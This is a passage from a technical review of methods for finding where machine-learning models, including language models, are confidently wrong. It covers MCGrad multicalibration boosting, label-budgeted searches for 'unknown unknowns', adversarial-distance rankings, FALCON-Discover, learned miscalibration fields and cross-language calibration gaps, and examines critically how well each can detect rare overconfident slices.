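On those 11 datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error over a large, automatically generated set of groups by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. Tax and colleagues say this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. But the comparison favours MCGrad because the model being corrected was a logistic regression, and MCGrad's boosted trees can learn patterns that a logistic regression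 can't. Part of the gain probably comes from adding a stronger model. On a short list of groups named in advance, MCGrad's average improvement was 54%, close to the 51% of a rival method that also uses boosted trees.

### Results at Meta

The production tests are harder to explain this way. On one of Meta's platforms, Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to 27 models that were already boosted trees with Platt scaling, and ran A/B tests, which split live traffic between two versions of a system. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of the tests, and the platform adopted it in those cases.

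On a second platform, they compared about 120 production models with and without MCGrad on test data. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of the models and ECE for 86.0%. For the median model, log loss fell by 1.4% and ECE by 54%. In a later round with 65 models, it improved log loss for 80.3%.

Some models got worse. ECE rose by at least 7.6% for about a tenth of the models in the first round, and by at least 26% for about a tenth in the second. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found errors in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. Early stopping can't prevent this kind of harm, because it checks only data that resemble the training set. They warn that the same problem can arise when the population changes after deployment.

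These results are good evidence that boosting on the model's own predictions is practical and usually beneficial, but much weaker evidence that it finds hidden slices, since log loss and ECE are averages over all inputs. MCGrad also isn't designed to report a slice. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.methods* includes a function that ranks features by how much they contributed to the first round, which might point an engineer to a feature such as age but not to a particular age group. The published tests cover only yes-or-no predictions from tabular features. Tax and colleagues suggest using embeddings for text and images but didn't test them.

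### Convergence and early stopping

When MCGrad first appeared, nobody had proved that its rounds converge. Each round removes errors that trees can find using the previous predictions, but multicalibration concerns errors in the new ones. If the predictions barely change between rounds, removing the first kind of error nearly removes the second. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, proved that the smallest change in predictions between rounds, over the first $T$ rounds, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks with it. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. For log loss, the proof requires the log-odds to stay bounded, but they can grow without limit if the trees separate the two outcomes perfectly.

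Their bound for new data is much weaker, of order $(p/n)^{1/6}$ for $n$ records and $p$ possible weak learners (here, trees). With 1,000 weak learners and a million records, this is 0.32 before any constants. The bound also assumes that the weak learners respond smoothly to the prediction, which trees with sharp splits do not. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* proves a guarantee for the worst test in a class, provided that the trees can confine a correction to a range of predictions and that the final predictions are rounded. But like the earlier guarantees, it weights the error on each slice by how common the slice is, so it hardly limits the error on rare slices.

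Haimovich and colleagues also ran the method on five datasets. Training error kept falling, but held-out error could fall and then rise. Held-out error was lowest within two rounds with 2,000 records or fewer, and at around round six with more than 20,000. On the smaller datasets, it later rose by up to a third. Early stopping is therefore necessary, but it ends the search when the average error stops improving, even if errors remain in a rare slice.

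### A safeguard that restricts confident regions

Another safeguard limits how finely the trees can divide confident predictions. MCGrad can add up $f(1-f)$ over the examples in each leaf, where $f$ is the current prediction, and reject any split that creates a leaf whose total is below a minimum. For each example, $f(1-f)$ is the second derivative (Hessian) of the log loss with respect to the log-odds. Tax and colleagues set the default minimum to 20.

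| Prediction | $f(1-f)$ | Examples needed for a total of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | about 220 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | about 20,000 |

A region predicted at 0.99 therefore needs about 25 times as many examples as one predicted at 0.5. Confident regions need more examples because small ones often contain no errors by luck. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated at 99% and a leaf holds 160 answers. There is a 20% chance that all 160 are right, and the trees could then lower the training loss by pushing the confidence towards 100%. With 2,000 answers, the chance is about two in a billion. When $f$ is close to 1, the total is roughly the expected number of errors, so the rule requires a leaf large enough for that number to be about 20.

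The rule doesn't depend on how many errors occurred. Suppose the training data contain 200 answers about paediatric doses, all at 99% confidence, and 100 are wrong. At that confidence, two errors would be expected, so chance can't explain the result. But the total for these answers is only 1.98, so the rule prevents the trees from giving them their own leaf.

The trees could still correct a larger region that includes the 200 paediatric answers. Combining them with 1,820 others that are 99% accurate gives a region with an accuracy of about 94%. Lowering the confidence of every answer in the region to 94% makes the other answers underconfident and leaves the paediatric ones overconfident by 44 points. Even at the new confidence, the 200 answers have a total of only 11, so a later tree can't separate them either. Several overlapping corrections might do better if the errors follow patterns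 that larger regions share.

The evidence that the safeguard is useful comes mainly from the largest public dataset, where the task is to predict employment for 3.2 million people. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error from 87 to 7 with a minimum of 20, but only to 31 with a minimum of 0.001. The difference was small on the other datasets. Tax and colleagues report no test of how the safeguard affects a rare slice of confident errors.

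It is also unclear how widely the rule applies. Meta's released code requires 160 examples per leaf but sets no minimum total, so it uses the default from LightGBM, the library that trains the trees. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.tuning* lists that default as 0.001 and lets users tune the minimum total up to 1,200. At 0.001, the rule would almost never block a leaf of 160 examples, so the trees could isolate the paediatric answers but would have less protection against lucky streaks. For a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even 160 examples require 1.6 million labelled records. At 99% confidence, a minimum total of 20 would require about 20 million.

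### What an average improvement can show

Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to a slice where the model is 99% confident but right only half the time. Lowering its confidence there to 50% would reduce the log loss from 2.31 to 0.69 on the slice, but by only 0.00016 on average over all inputs. The average log loss on Tax and colleagues' public datasets was about 0.41, so a perfect correction of this slice would improve it by 0.04%. The median improvement at Meta was 1.4% in one round of tests and 0.9% in the other. These improvements show that MCGrad corrected errors affecting many inputs, but they would be almost the same whether or not it had corrected this slice.

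They would also look almost the same if MCGrad had created the problem. Raising the confidence on such a slice from a correct 50% to 99% would worsen the overall result by the same 0.04%, which a small gain elsewhere would hide. The 24 successful A/B tests therefore can't rule out new confident errors on rare inputs.

Reporting the worst group instead of an average only partly solves this. Tax and colleagues' multicalibration error divides each group's gap by its sampling noise, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a gap. The same gap scores ten times higher on a group a hundred times larger. At 80% confidence, a 40-point gap on ten examples scores 3.2, whereas a 4-point gap on 10,000 examples scores 10. This makes sense for avoiding false alarms, but the highest-scoring group may not be the one where the model's confidence is most dangerously wrong.

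## Searching for confident errors with a limited labelling budget

Boosting auditors learn from labelled data, but someone who buys a finished model may have plenty of inputs and hardly any labels. For example, a hospital could run a purchased X-ray model on 100,000 old images, but its radiologist might only have time to check 100. The methods in this section choose which 100 to check from among the model's confident predictions. The radiologist acts as the oracle, which means she provides the labels.

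These methods look for confident errors, which this literature calls "unknown unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* contrasts them with examples that a model is unsure about and can pass to a person. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for types of failure that testing has not yet revealed.

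### The "Beat the Machine" game

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game in which people earn money by finding a classifier's mistakes. Its example is a company that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in 1,000. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone who checks random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it labelled harmless. Checking the pages the classifier is least certain about reveals more errors, but the company already had reason to expect most of them.

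Players submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident. In an early version, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hateful pages the classifier had missed.

They compared the game with a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's scores. For hate speech, 27% of the pages players submitted were errors, against 9% of the sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The comparison somewhat favours the game. Players saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped.

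The errors the players found also shared patterns. A new model trained on some of them could tell missed hateful pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones among the rest, which would be unlikely if every error were a one-off. The model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different kinds of error. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later gave people more help with the search. Its method learns simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, and people try to find inputs that contradict those rules.

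### Searching with a bandit

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, introduced the first algorithm for finding a model's confident errors with a limited labelling budget. The algorithm picks the inputs, and people only label them. It needs the model's predictions and confidences, but not its internals or training data.

1. Choose a class for which false positives are costly, and keep the inputs that the model assigns to it with confidence above 65%.
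2. Divide these inputs into partitions whose members have similar features and similar confidence. Each partition has a short description, such as the presence of certain words.
3. Label one random input from each partition.
4. From then on, give each partition a score: its average reward so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_i}$, where $n$ is the total number of labels and $n_i$ the number in that partition. Label a random input from the partition with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

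The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for each error it finds and subtracts a small penalty for each label. Step 4 treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Suppose the search has labelled ten inputs in each of two partitions, and found six errors in the first and one in the second. Both have the same bonus, so the search continues with the first, which has the higher error rate. If errors continue at that rate, the first partition stays ahead until it has about 50 labels. By then the second partition's bonus exceeds the first's by enough to offset its lower error rate, and the search samples from the second partition again.

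A partition can run out of errors, so the algorithm gives less weight to older results. Each result's weight is the number of unlabelled inputs left in the partition now, divided by the number left when the result came in.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on three text datasets and a set of cat and dog photographs. In three of the four, they created confident errors by removing groups from the training data. For example, all the dogs in the training photographs were black and none of the cats were, so a model could confidently label a white dog as a cat. In the fourth, they trained the model on electronics reviews and had it classify book reviews. The labelling budget was 20% of the confident predictions.

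The search scored higher than labelling inputs at random, labelling the least confident predictions, or labelling the inputs least like the training data. On the photographs, it often chose partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It chose white cats less often because the model had seen them in training and made few mistakes on them.

This approach assumes that confident errors cluster, because otherwise finding one gives no clue to where the next one is. It also assumes that the available features can describe the clusters, because otherwise no search can do better than random labelling. In the tests, errors were more concentrated in some partitions than they would be under random grouping. But this is limited evidence that confident errors cluster, because the researchers had mostly built the clusters into the data.

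Rare slices can break the second assumption. Suppose a million confident inputs include 100 questions about paediatric doses, on which the model is right 40% of the time. If those questions have their own partition, each label spent there has a 60% chance of exposing an error. If they share a partition with 9,900 other inputs on which the model is 80% accurate, they raise the partition's error rate only from 20% to 20.4%, which is too little to make the bandit sample it more. The questions are unlikely to have their own partition, because Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest drawing candidate descriptions from an algorithm that looks for frequent patterns.

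### Rewarding varied errors

The bandit receives the same reward for a tenth photograph of the same kind of animal as for the first example of a new failure, so it can keep returning similar errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, showed this on another version of the cat and dog data. The first five errors from the best bandit strategy were near-duplicates, mostly tabby cats near a cage.

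They proposed a reward, or utility, based on how much of the data the errors "cover":

$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of errors found, $c_x$ is the model's confidence on input $x$, and the similarity falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Only the nearest known error counts for each input, so a near-duplicate of an error already found adds almost nothing. The search labels the input with the highest expected gain.

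This reward also favours common failures over rare ones. An error with 1,000 close neighbours can earn roughly 100 times as much as an equally serious error with ten. Bansal and Weld intended this, and they criticise the bandit for rewarding rare and common errors equally. Favouring common failures suits a user who wants an overview of a model's limits, but it makes rare, dangerous failures harder to find.

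Bansal and Weld's search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit on four datasets, and on average 61% of what a similar search could achieve if given every error in advance. The comparison with the bandit is a weak test, because the bandit was not designed to maximise coverage. Bansal and Weld also report beating a search that labels the least confident predictions. But Maurer and Bennette (2018) found the opposite on samples from the same datasets, in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. They point out that the coverage reward depends on the confidence of an error's neighbours, not on that of the error itself, so a search can do well by collecting many low-confidence errors.

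### Errors that a calibrated model should make

Maurer and Bennette also have a more basic objection to both searches. Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, so finding them doesn't show that its confidence is wrong. At the usual confidence threshold of 65%, up to 35% of a calibrated model's confident predictions can be wrong.

Their solution is to count errors relative to the number that the stated confidence implies. They call this the standardized discovery ratio, after a medical statistic that compares a group's deaths with the number expected from the patients' initial risk:

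$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_q (1 - c_q)}$$

The sum is over every input the oracle labelled. Suppose it labels 60 answers with 95% confidence and 40 with 80%. The confidences imply 3 + 8 = 11 errors. If the search finds 11, the ratio is 1, which shows no sign of overconfidence. If it finds 33, the ratio is 3 and the average residual is −0.22.

A ratio above 1 always means a negative average residual, but the ratio gives more weight to gaps at high confidence. Of the questions compared earlier, the drug-interaction questions have a ratio of 1 and the dose questions have a ratio of 10.

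The ratio of observed to expected errors is noisy in small searches. Twenty answers at 95% confidence should contain one error on average, so three errors give a ratio of 3. A calibrated model would make at least three about 8% of the time. Stopping the search when the ratio looks best makes a high ratio by chance even more likely, so a high ratio needs to be confirmed on fresh data.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, add that a ratio above 1 from a search doesn't prove a model overconfident, because the search did not sample at random. This is true of the model's confidence overall. A model that is 80% accurate at 80% confidence could still have a slice with 40% accuracy, and a search confined to that slice would have a ratio of about 3. But an auditor is looking for such slices. If the confidence were correct for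 every individual input, no search that chose each input before seeing its label could average more errors than expected. A ratio reliably above 1 is therefore good evidence that the model's confidence is too high for some of the labelled inputs.

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search with overconfidence in mind. Its reward, the facility-locations utility, comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers:

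$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1-c_q} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{q \in S} d(x,q)$$

The first term gives more weight to errors made with higher confidence. The second subtracts the average distance from the $n$ inputs to the nearest error found, which encourages the search to spread out. After each label, a logistic regression updates the estimated chance of error on every remaining input.

Under the first term, an error at 99% confidence earns a reward of 4.6 and an error at 65% earns 1.05. In a calibrated model, a prediction at 65% is 35 times as likely to be wrong as one at 99%, so labelling it has the higher expected reward, 0.37 against 0.05. The search should therefore favour very confident predictions only once the labels suggest that those predictions are wrong more often than their confidence implies. Maurer and Bennette chose the logarithm to keep the search from using its budget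 on "incredibly rare" errors.

They ran four searches on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets, with a budget of 100 labels. On two datasets, the models were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, and all four searches did about equally well. On the other two, the overconfidence was at higher confidence levels, and the new search typically had the highest ratio. For the cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

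### Looking for fragile predictions

Bennette and colleagues rank predictions without any labels. They reason that a confident prediction may rest on a superficial feature, such as light-coloured fur, in which case a small change to the image would reverse it. For each image, they look for the smallest pixel change that alters the model's answer. They start from a heavily distorted version that gets a different answer and move it towards the original for as long as the answer stays different.

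Less confident predictions are generally easier to reverse, so the search fits a curve that gives the typical change to an image needed to reverse its prediction at each confidence level. An image's adversarial distance is the change it needs minus the typical change at its confidence level. The oracle labels the images with the lowest distances first. Unlike the bandit, the search therefore compares each prediction with others of similar confidence.

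The researchers tested the method on photographs of animals, faces and footwear, after applying temperature scaling to each model. On the animal photographs, where the model was nearly calibrated, the new search had an average ratio of about 4 after 20 labels and more than 2 after 50. The bandit, the coverage search and random labelling all stayed near 1. Many of the errors were on photographs of dogs with light fur or on a light background. The model was trained on no photographs of black cats, so it apparently learned to associate light colours with cats.

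This is the best evidence in this line of work that a search can find misplaced confidence an overall check would miss. On all three datasets, the errors were about as spread out as those from the coverage search, but so were those from random labelling, so a special reward for variety may add little. The falling ratio means that the most fragile predictions were the most error-prone and that further labels were less productive.

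*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other numerical data by training a neural network to imitate the model and using that network to find small changes. On a text dataset where the model showed little or no overconfidence, the ratio was close to 1, as it should be. It was about 2 on a dataset of speech sounds and much higher on a dataset of yeast proteins. These datasets had only two to ten features, and the researchers expect the method to do worse with many more.

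A ranking that needs no labels could in principle put a rare slice at the top, but these experiments can't show whether it would. Each run searched 2,000 images, or 250 records in the later study, and a pool of that size would usually contain no examples from a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

Some searches for language models' errors use a similar approach but ignore confidence. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with questions on random Wikipedia paragraphs, then moves to paragraphs similar to those where the model failed. The error rate averaged 38% over eight models, most of them now old, compared with 30% for an earlier method. Because the search doesn't consider confidence, these errors could be on difficult questions where the models were rightly unsure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also searches under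 a fixed budget, but it looks for "recurring, high-prevalence failures" rather than rare ones.

### FALCON-Discover

Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, return to tabular data and define a confident error as a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. They propose that such errors concentrate where a model is certain despite weak evidence, and they measure three kinds of signal for each prediction:

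- **Certainty:** the model's confidence, and two other quantities calculated from it.
- **Support:** how close the input is to the bulk of the training data, and how far its nearest neighbours agree with one another.
- **Stability:** how much the prediction changes when the input is mixed with 10% to 30% of a nearby training example.

Cenacchi and colleagues train a logistic regression on labelled validation data to combine these signals into a ranking. They also test simpler fixed formulas, including one that uses only stability. They review the top-ranked 20% of all test predictions and measure the share of confident errors caught. The table shows the results at the 90% threshold, alongside the range that random review would produce 95% of the time.

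| Dataset | Best earlier method | FALCON-Discover | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 10.8% | 72.8% | 13–27% |
| Bank Marketing | 21.2% | 74.0% | 12–29% |
| MiniBooNE (physics) | 31.4% | 66.9% | 15–25% |
| Magic Telescope | 7.5% | 22.1% | 11–32% |
| Nomao | 65.4% | 72.8% | 14–27% |
| Spambase | 46.8% | 43.7% | 12–29% |
| Phoneme | 51.1% | 33.3% | 9–33% |

The Adult test set had an average of 117 confident errors. FALCON-Discover caught 84 of them, and the best earlier method caught about 11. The gains on Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE were also large. But on Magic Telescope, FALCON-Discover was no better than random review, and on Spambase and Phoneme, the best earlier method caught more. Some of these results are based on very few errors. For Phoneme, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods runs from −67 to +33 percentage points.

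On Adult, reviewing a random 20% would catch about 20% of the confident errors, almost twice as many as the best earlier method, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. Reviewing the most confident predictions first caught only 2.5%, as expected, because predictions at 99% confidence are usually wrong less often than those at 90%.

The paper's tables also count against its explanation. On the three strongest datasets, the full model caught an average of 72.3% of confident errors, but a version with only the certainty signals caught 79.7%. Support alone caught 33.2% and stability alone 28.6%. The regions where confident errors concentrated had high support and low instability, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. On Adult, the top region contained 74% of the confident errors, but its support was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the average prediction there moved by less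 than one percentage point.

Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that certainty is the main signal on these datasets, but argue that support and stability still help explain and locate the errors, and that stability matters more elsewhere. On Nomao, the stability formula alone caught 72.8%, compared with 56.1% for the learned ranking. But stability may partly reflect confidence, because a prediction of 0.999 usually moves less than one of 0.91.

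A simpler explanation is that the ranking mostly picks predictions just above the 90% threshold. Predictions below it can't count as confident errors, and those far above it are rarely wrong. A perfectly calibrated model could produce almost the same result, as these invented figures show:

| Confidence | Average | Predictions | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | – | 4,000 | 0 by definition |
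| 90–95% | 92.5% | 2,000 | 150 |
| Above 95% | 99% | 4,000 | 40 |

Reviewing the middle row, which holds 20% of the predictions, catches 150 of the 190 confident errors, or 79%. Reviewing the most confident 20% catches at most about 11%. Yet the model has no misplaced confidence, and the middle row's standardized discovery ratio is exactly 1.

The learned ranking can find this rule. One of its certainty signals is entropy, which falls as confidence rises. Adding entropy to 2.5 times the confidence gives a score that peaks at 92% confidence. Testing other thresholds doesn't rule this out if the ranking learns from new labels for each threshold, because the peak can move with the threshold.

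Two other results fit this explanation. After ordinary Platt scaling, the ECE on Adult was only 0.6%, although ECE can be low when errors cancel out. The top region on Adult was 96.8% accurate, which is what a calibrated model would achieve at an average confidence of 96.8%. At that accuracy, the region would need at least 2,700 people to contain its roughly 86 confident errors, so it is not a small group of unreliable predictions.

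This doesn't prove that the ranking has found only the threshold. Cenacchi and colleagues could test this by adding two things missing from their comparisons: a baseline that starts at 90% confidence and works upwards, and the standardized discovery ratio of the predictions they review.

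## Measurements of local miscalibration in language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured local miscalibration in twelve language models, using an auditor they built to map where a model's confidence is too high or too low. They found plenty of it, but nearly all of it was in large regions.

### How the miscalibration field works

The auditor estimates the average residual at each input $x$, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the miscalibration field:

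$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y - f(x) \mid x\,]$$

A negative value means overconfidence. A single residual is too noisy to estimate this average, so the auditor averages over similar inputs. The hard part is deciding which inputs count as similar. In the earlier example, the average residual was −0.10 for dose questions and +0.10 for coding questions. A neighbourhood with equal numbers of each averages zero, which hides both errors.

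The method learns its own notion of similarity:

1. **Represent.** Run the question through the language model and take its hidden state, the list of numbers in its final layer at the last token. A small network $\phi$ turns this list into a point in a new space.
2. **Average.** Estimate the field at $x$ as a weighted average of the residuals $r_i$ of labelled examples, with less weight on distant ones:

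$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\,r_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. **Separate.** Train $\phi$ to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible. Mixing dose and coding questions scores 0, and separating them scores 0.01, so training pulls apart inputs whose errors would cancel.
4. **Penalise small neighbourhoods.** Otherwise $\phi$ could put every example on its own, where the estimate is just that example's residual. A perfectly calibrated model at 80% confidence would then score 0.16, sixteen times as much as the real pattern in step 3.

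The penalty uses the neighbourhood mass $m_i$, which is the sum of the weights around example $i$. The full training loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_i \hat\delta(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i \max(0,\; m_{\min}-m_i)^2$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set $m_{\min}$ to 20. They choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ by adding the estimated field to the model's confidence and keeping the values that give the best Brier score on held-out data.

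They first tested the method on simulated data with a known field. One dataset had three clusters, which were overconfident, calibrated and underconfident. Its overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method still found the local errors, and its estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. In a second set of tests, the error rose and fell in waves across the inputs. The method recovered the field well except when the waves were both weak and close together. An ordinary network trained to predict the residual worked on wide waves but failed on the narrowest ones, even when the error was strong. These inputs had only two dimensions, and neither test was designed to include a rare region.

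### Twelve base models on four benchmarks

The study on real benchmarks used base models, which have not had the post-training that turns them into assistants. The models came from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, are multiple-choice exams, and $f$ is the probability the model assigns to the chosen option. The fourth, HH-RLHF, asks which of two responses a person preferred.

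Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured heterogeneity in two ways. The first is the standard deviation of the estimated field. For the second, they put inputs with an estimate below −0.05 in an overconfident slice and those above +0.05 in an underconfident slice. They then computed a smoothed ECE for each slice on test data and measured how much the worse slice's error exceeded the model's overall error. This gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 model–dataset pairs and below 0.01 in 13. The largest was 0.13, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF.

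The standard deviation is hard to interpret on HH-RLHF, because $f$ there is the probability that the first response won. If a model is too sure of whichever response it prefers, its residuals will be negative when it favours the first response and positive when it favours the second, so the field will vary widely even if the topic makes no difference. The gap is a safer measure, because the overall error it subtracts already includes this kind of overconfidence.

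A search for the worst slice will usually find some gap, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran theirs on shuffled labels. For each of six model-dataset pairs, they shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times and repeated the whole search. The real gaps were between 0.049 and 0.135, and the average shuffled gaps were between 0 and 0.063. The real gap was larger in every pair, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF the shuffled gap was almost half as large. They chose these six pairs because they had already found moderate or high heterogeneity in them, and they didn't run this check on the other 42. They resampled the test data to get confidence intervals for all the pairs, and the interval for the largest gap was 0.116 to 0.148. These intervals treat the learned field as fixed, so they don't account for the search.

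The field can also correct the model's confidence. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling reduced the overall error, but they were less consistent inside the discovered slices and often worsened calibration on inputs that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the field reduced the error in both kinds of slice and did little harm elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression on the worst slice was greatest where the field varied most. The comparison somewhat favours the field-based correction, because the same field defined the slices.

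In several model families, heterogeneity increased with model size. On HH-RLHF, the gap for Qwen3 rose from 0.083 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.101 at 4 billion and 0.132 at 8 billion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models improve faster in some domains than in others. But Gemma 3 did not show this trend on the same benchmark, with gaps of 0.067, 0.002 and 0.040. Extrapolating from models this small to the largest current ones would be a guess.

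### Why the discovered regions are large

For rare failures, the most important result is the size of the slices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that "the discovered regimes are not rare edge cases" and report that the worst slice held 41% of the test examples on average among the 18 pairs with a large gap.

That figure doesn't match their detailed results, where the sizes for the same 18 pairs average about 26%. The reported median of 49.8% is also higher than the largest size listed for these pairs, 48.3%. These discrepancies matter little here, since even 26% is 2,600 times 1 in 10,000. Only three of the 18 slices were below 5%. The smallest held 0.7% of the MMLU-Pro test set, or about eight questions, which is too few to establish much.

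The method would almost certainly miss rare slices, so their absence from the results isn't evidence that the models have none. It trains on batches of 1,024 examples, and the required neighbourhood mass of 20 is about 2% of a batch. A slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 contributes, on average, about one example every ten batches. A question from such a slice, such as one about paediatric doses, therefore has to share its neighbourhood with many questions from outside the slice.

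Averaging in calibrated examples can hide a small overconfident slice. When the method estimates the field on test data, it averages over at most 20,000 labelled examples, about two of which would come from the slice. If those two have an average residual of −0.40 and share a neighbourhood with 398 calibrated examples of equal weight, the estimate is −0.002, which is too close to zero to reach the −0.05 threshold for the overconfident slice.

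The penalty discourages small neighbourhoods without strictly forbidding them. In the simulations, values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01 generally worked best. At 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01 × 19² = 3.6 to an isolated example's share of the loss, while a larger estimate can reduce that share by at most 1. Lowering $m_{\min}$ would allow smaller regions, but with two labels from the slice the estimate would be mostly noise.

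### Multicalibrated confidence scores

An older approach starts from named groups of questions. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) were early to apply multicalibration to language models' answers, in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Text has no columns such as age or sex to define groups, so they clustered the questions' embeddings or asked a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is about mathematics. The models they used are now obsolete, but later work builds on their method.

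The standard algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and confidence level contained very few answers. A modified version pools neighbouring confidence levels and stops when held-out error no longer falls or when the next group to correct is too small.

On MMLU, they measured the average squared calibration error within each subject. For medicine, it was 0.062 before correction, 0.055 after ordinary calibration and 0.006 after their method. Their method was the best of the five compared in 10 of 16 subjects, but for religion its error was 0.064, against 0.033 for ordinary calibration.

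The algorithm corrects groups in order of their size multiplied by the squared gap. A 40-point gap on 1 in 10,000 questions has the same priority as a one-point gap on 16% of them. The algorithm also stops at small groups, so a rare group is even less likely to get its own correction.

Errors in confidence can also cancel out within a subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, after the confidence scores were corrected by topic. Answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80% were 74.7% accurate overall, which is within that range. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers. These figures imply that the first group had about 34 answers, so the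 exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be sampling noise alone.

To correct such errors, the method adds groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Adding these groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with topic groups alone. Groups based only on the reasoning also improved calibration within topics, so similar errors seem to recur across subjects. An auditor could therefore pool evidence from many topics when each has few labels. The evidence for correctness so far comes from one small model, and the method needs access to the reasoning text.

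### Differences between languages

Calibration can be measured separately for each language, a grouping that is known in advance. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on exam questions in 15 languages and reading-comprehension questions in 122. On the exam questions, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated everywhere, with an ECE of 28.7% in English and 27.2% elsewhere. Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, had a gap of only 1.6 percentage points between English and the other languages.

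The direction of the calibration error also varied, with Llama 3 mostly underconfident outside English and Aya, a model designed for many languages, overconfident in every language tested. In Yoruba, Llama 3 was right 27.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, but its ECE was 8.2%. In German it was right 44.4% of the time, with an ECE of 25.8%. An auditor that looks for wrong answers would report Yoruba first, although Llama 3's confidence was much less reliable in German.

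A single correction for all languages did little to improve Llama 3's calibration. Its average expected calibration error was 22.4% before correction, 23.4% after temperature scaling, and 20.2% after isotonic regression. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error to 3.1% by reading the confidence from intermediate layers and fitting a separate correction for each language.

Some of the measured difference may come from badly translated test questions. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had people check a sample of the same exam benchmark, MMMLU, and found major defects in 38 of 144 items, mostly answer options that no longer matched the original. A model that answers such an item sensibly is marked wrong. But bad translations probably don't explain all of the difference, because Zhou and colleagues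 found a similar one on two other benchmarks with free-form answers, where Llama 3's ECE was about twice as high outside English.

The method of scoring answers can also hide a group of questions on which a model is miscalibrated. When Yeom and colleagues scored the exam answers by exact match, their ten models were 19.8 points less accurate on Hindi questions than on English ones. With a language model as the judge, the difference shrank to 3.8 points because the judge accepted many wrong answers. An auditor relying on that judge would have missed most of the problem. Changing the language in which the models were asked for their confidence also shifted the ECE by up to 4 points, even with the answers held fixed.

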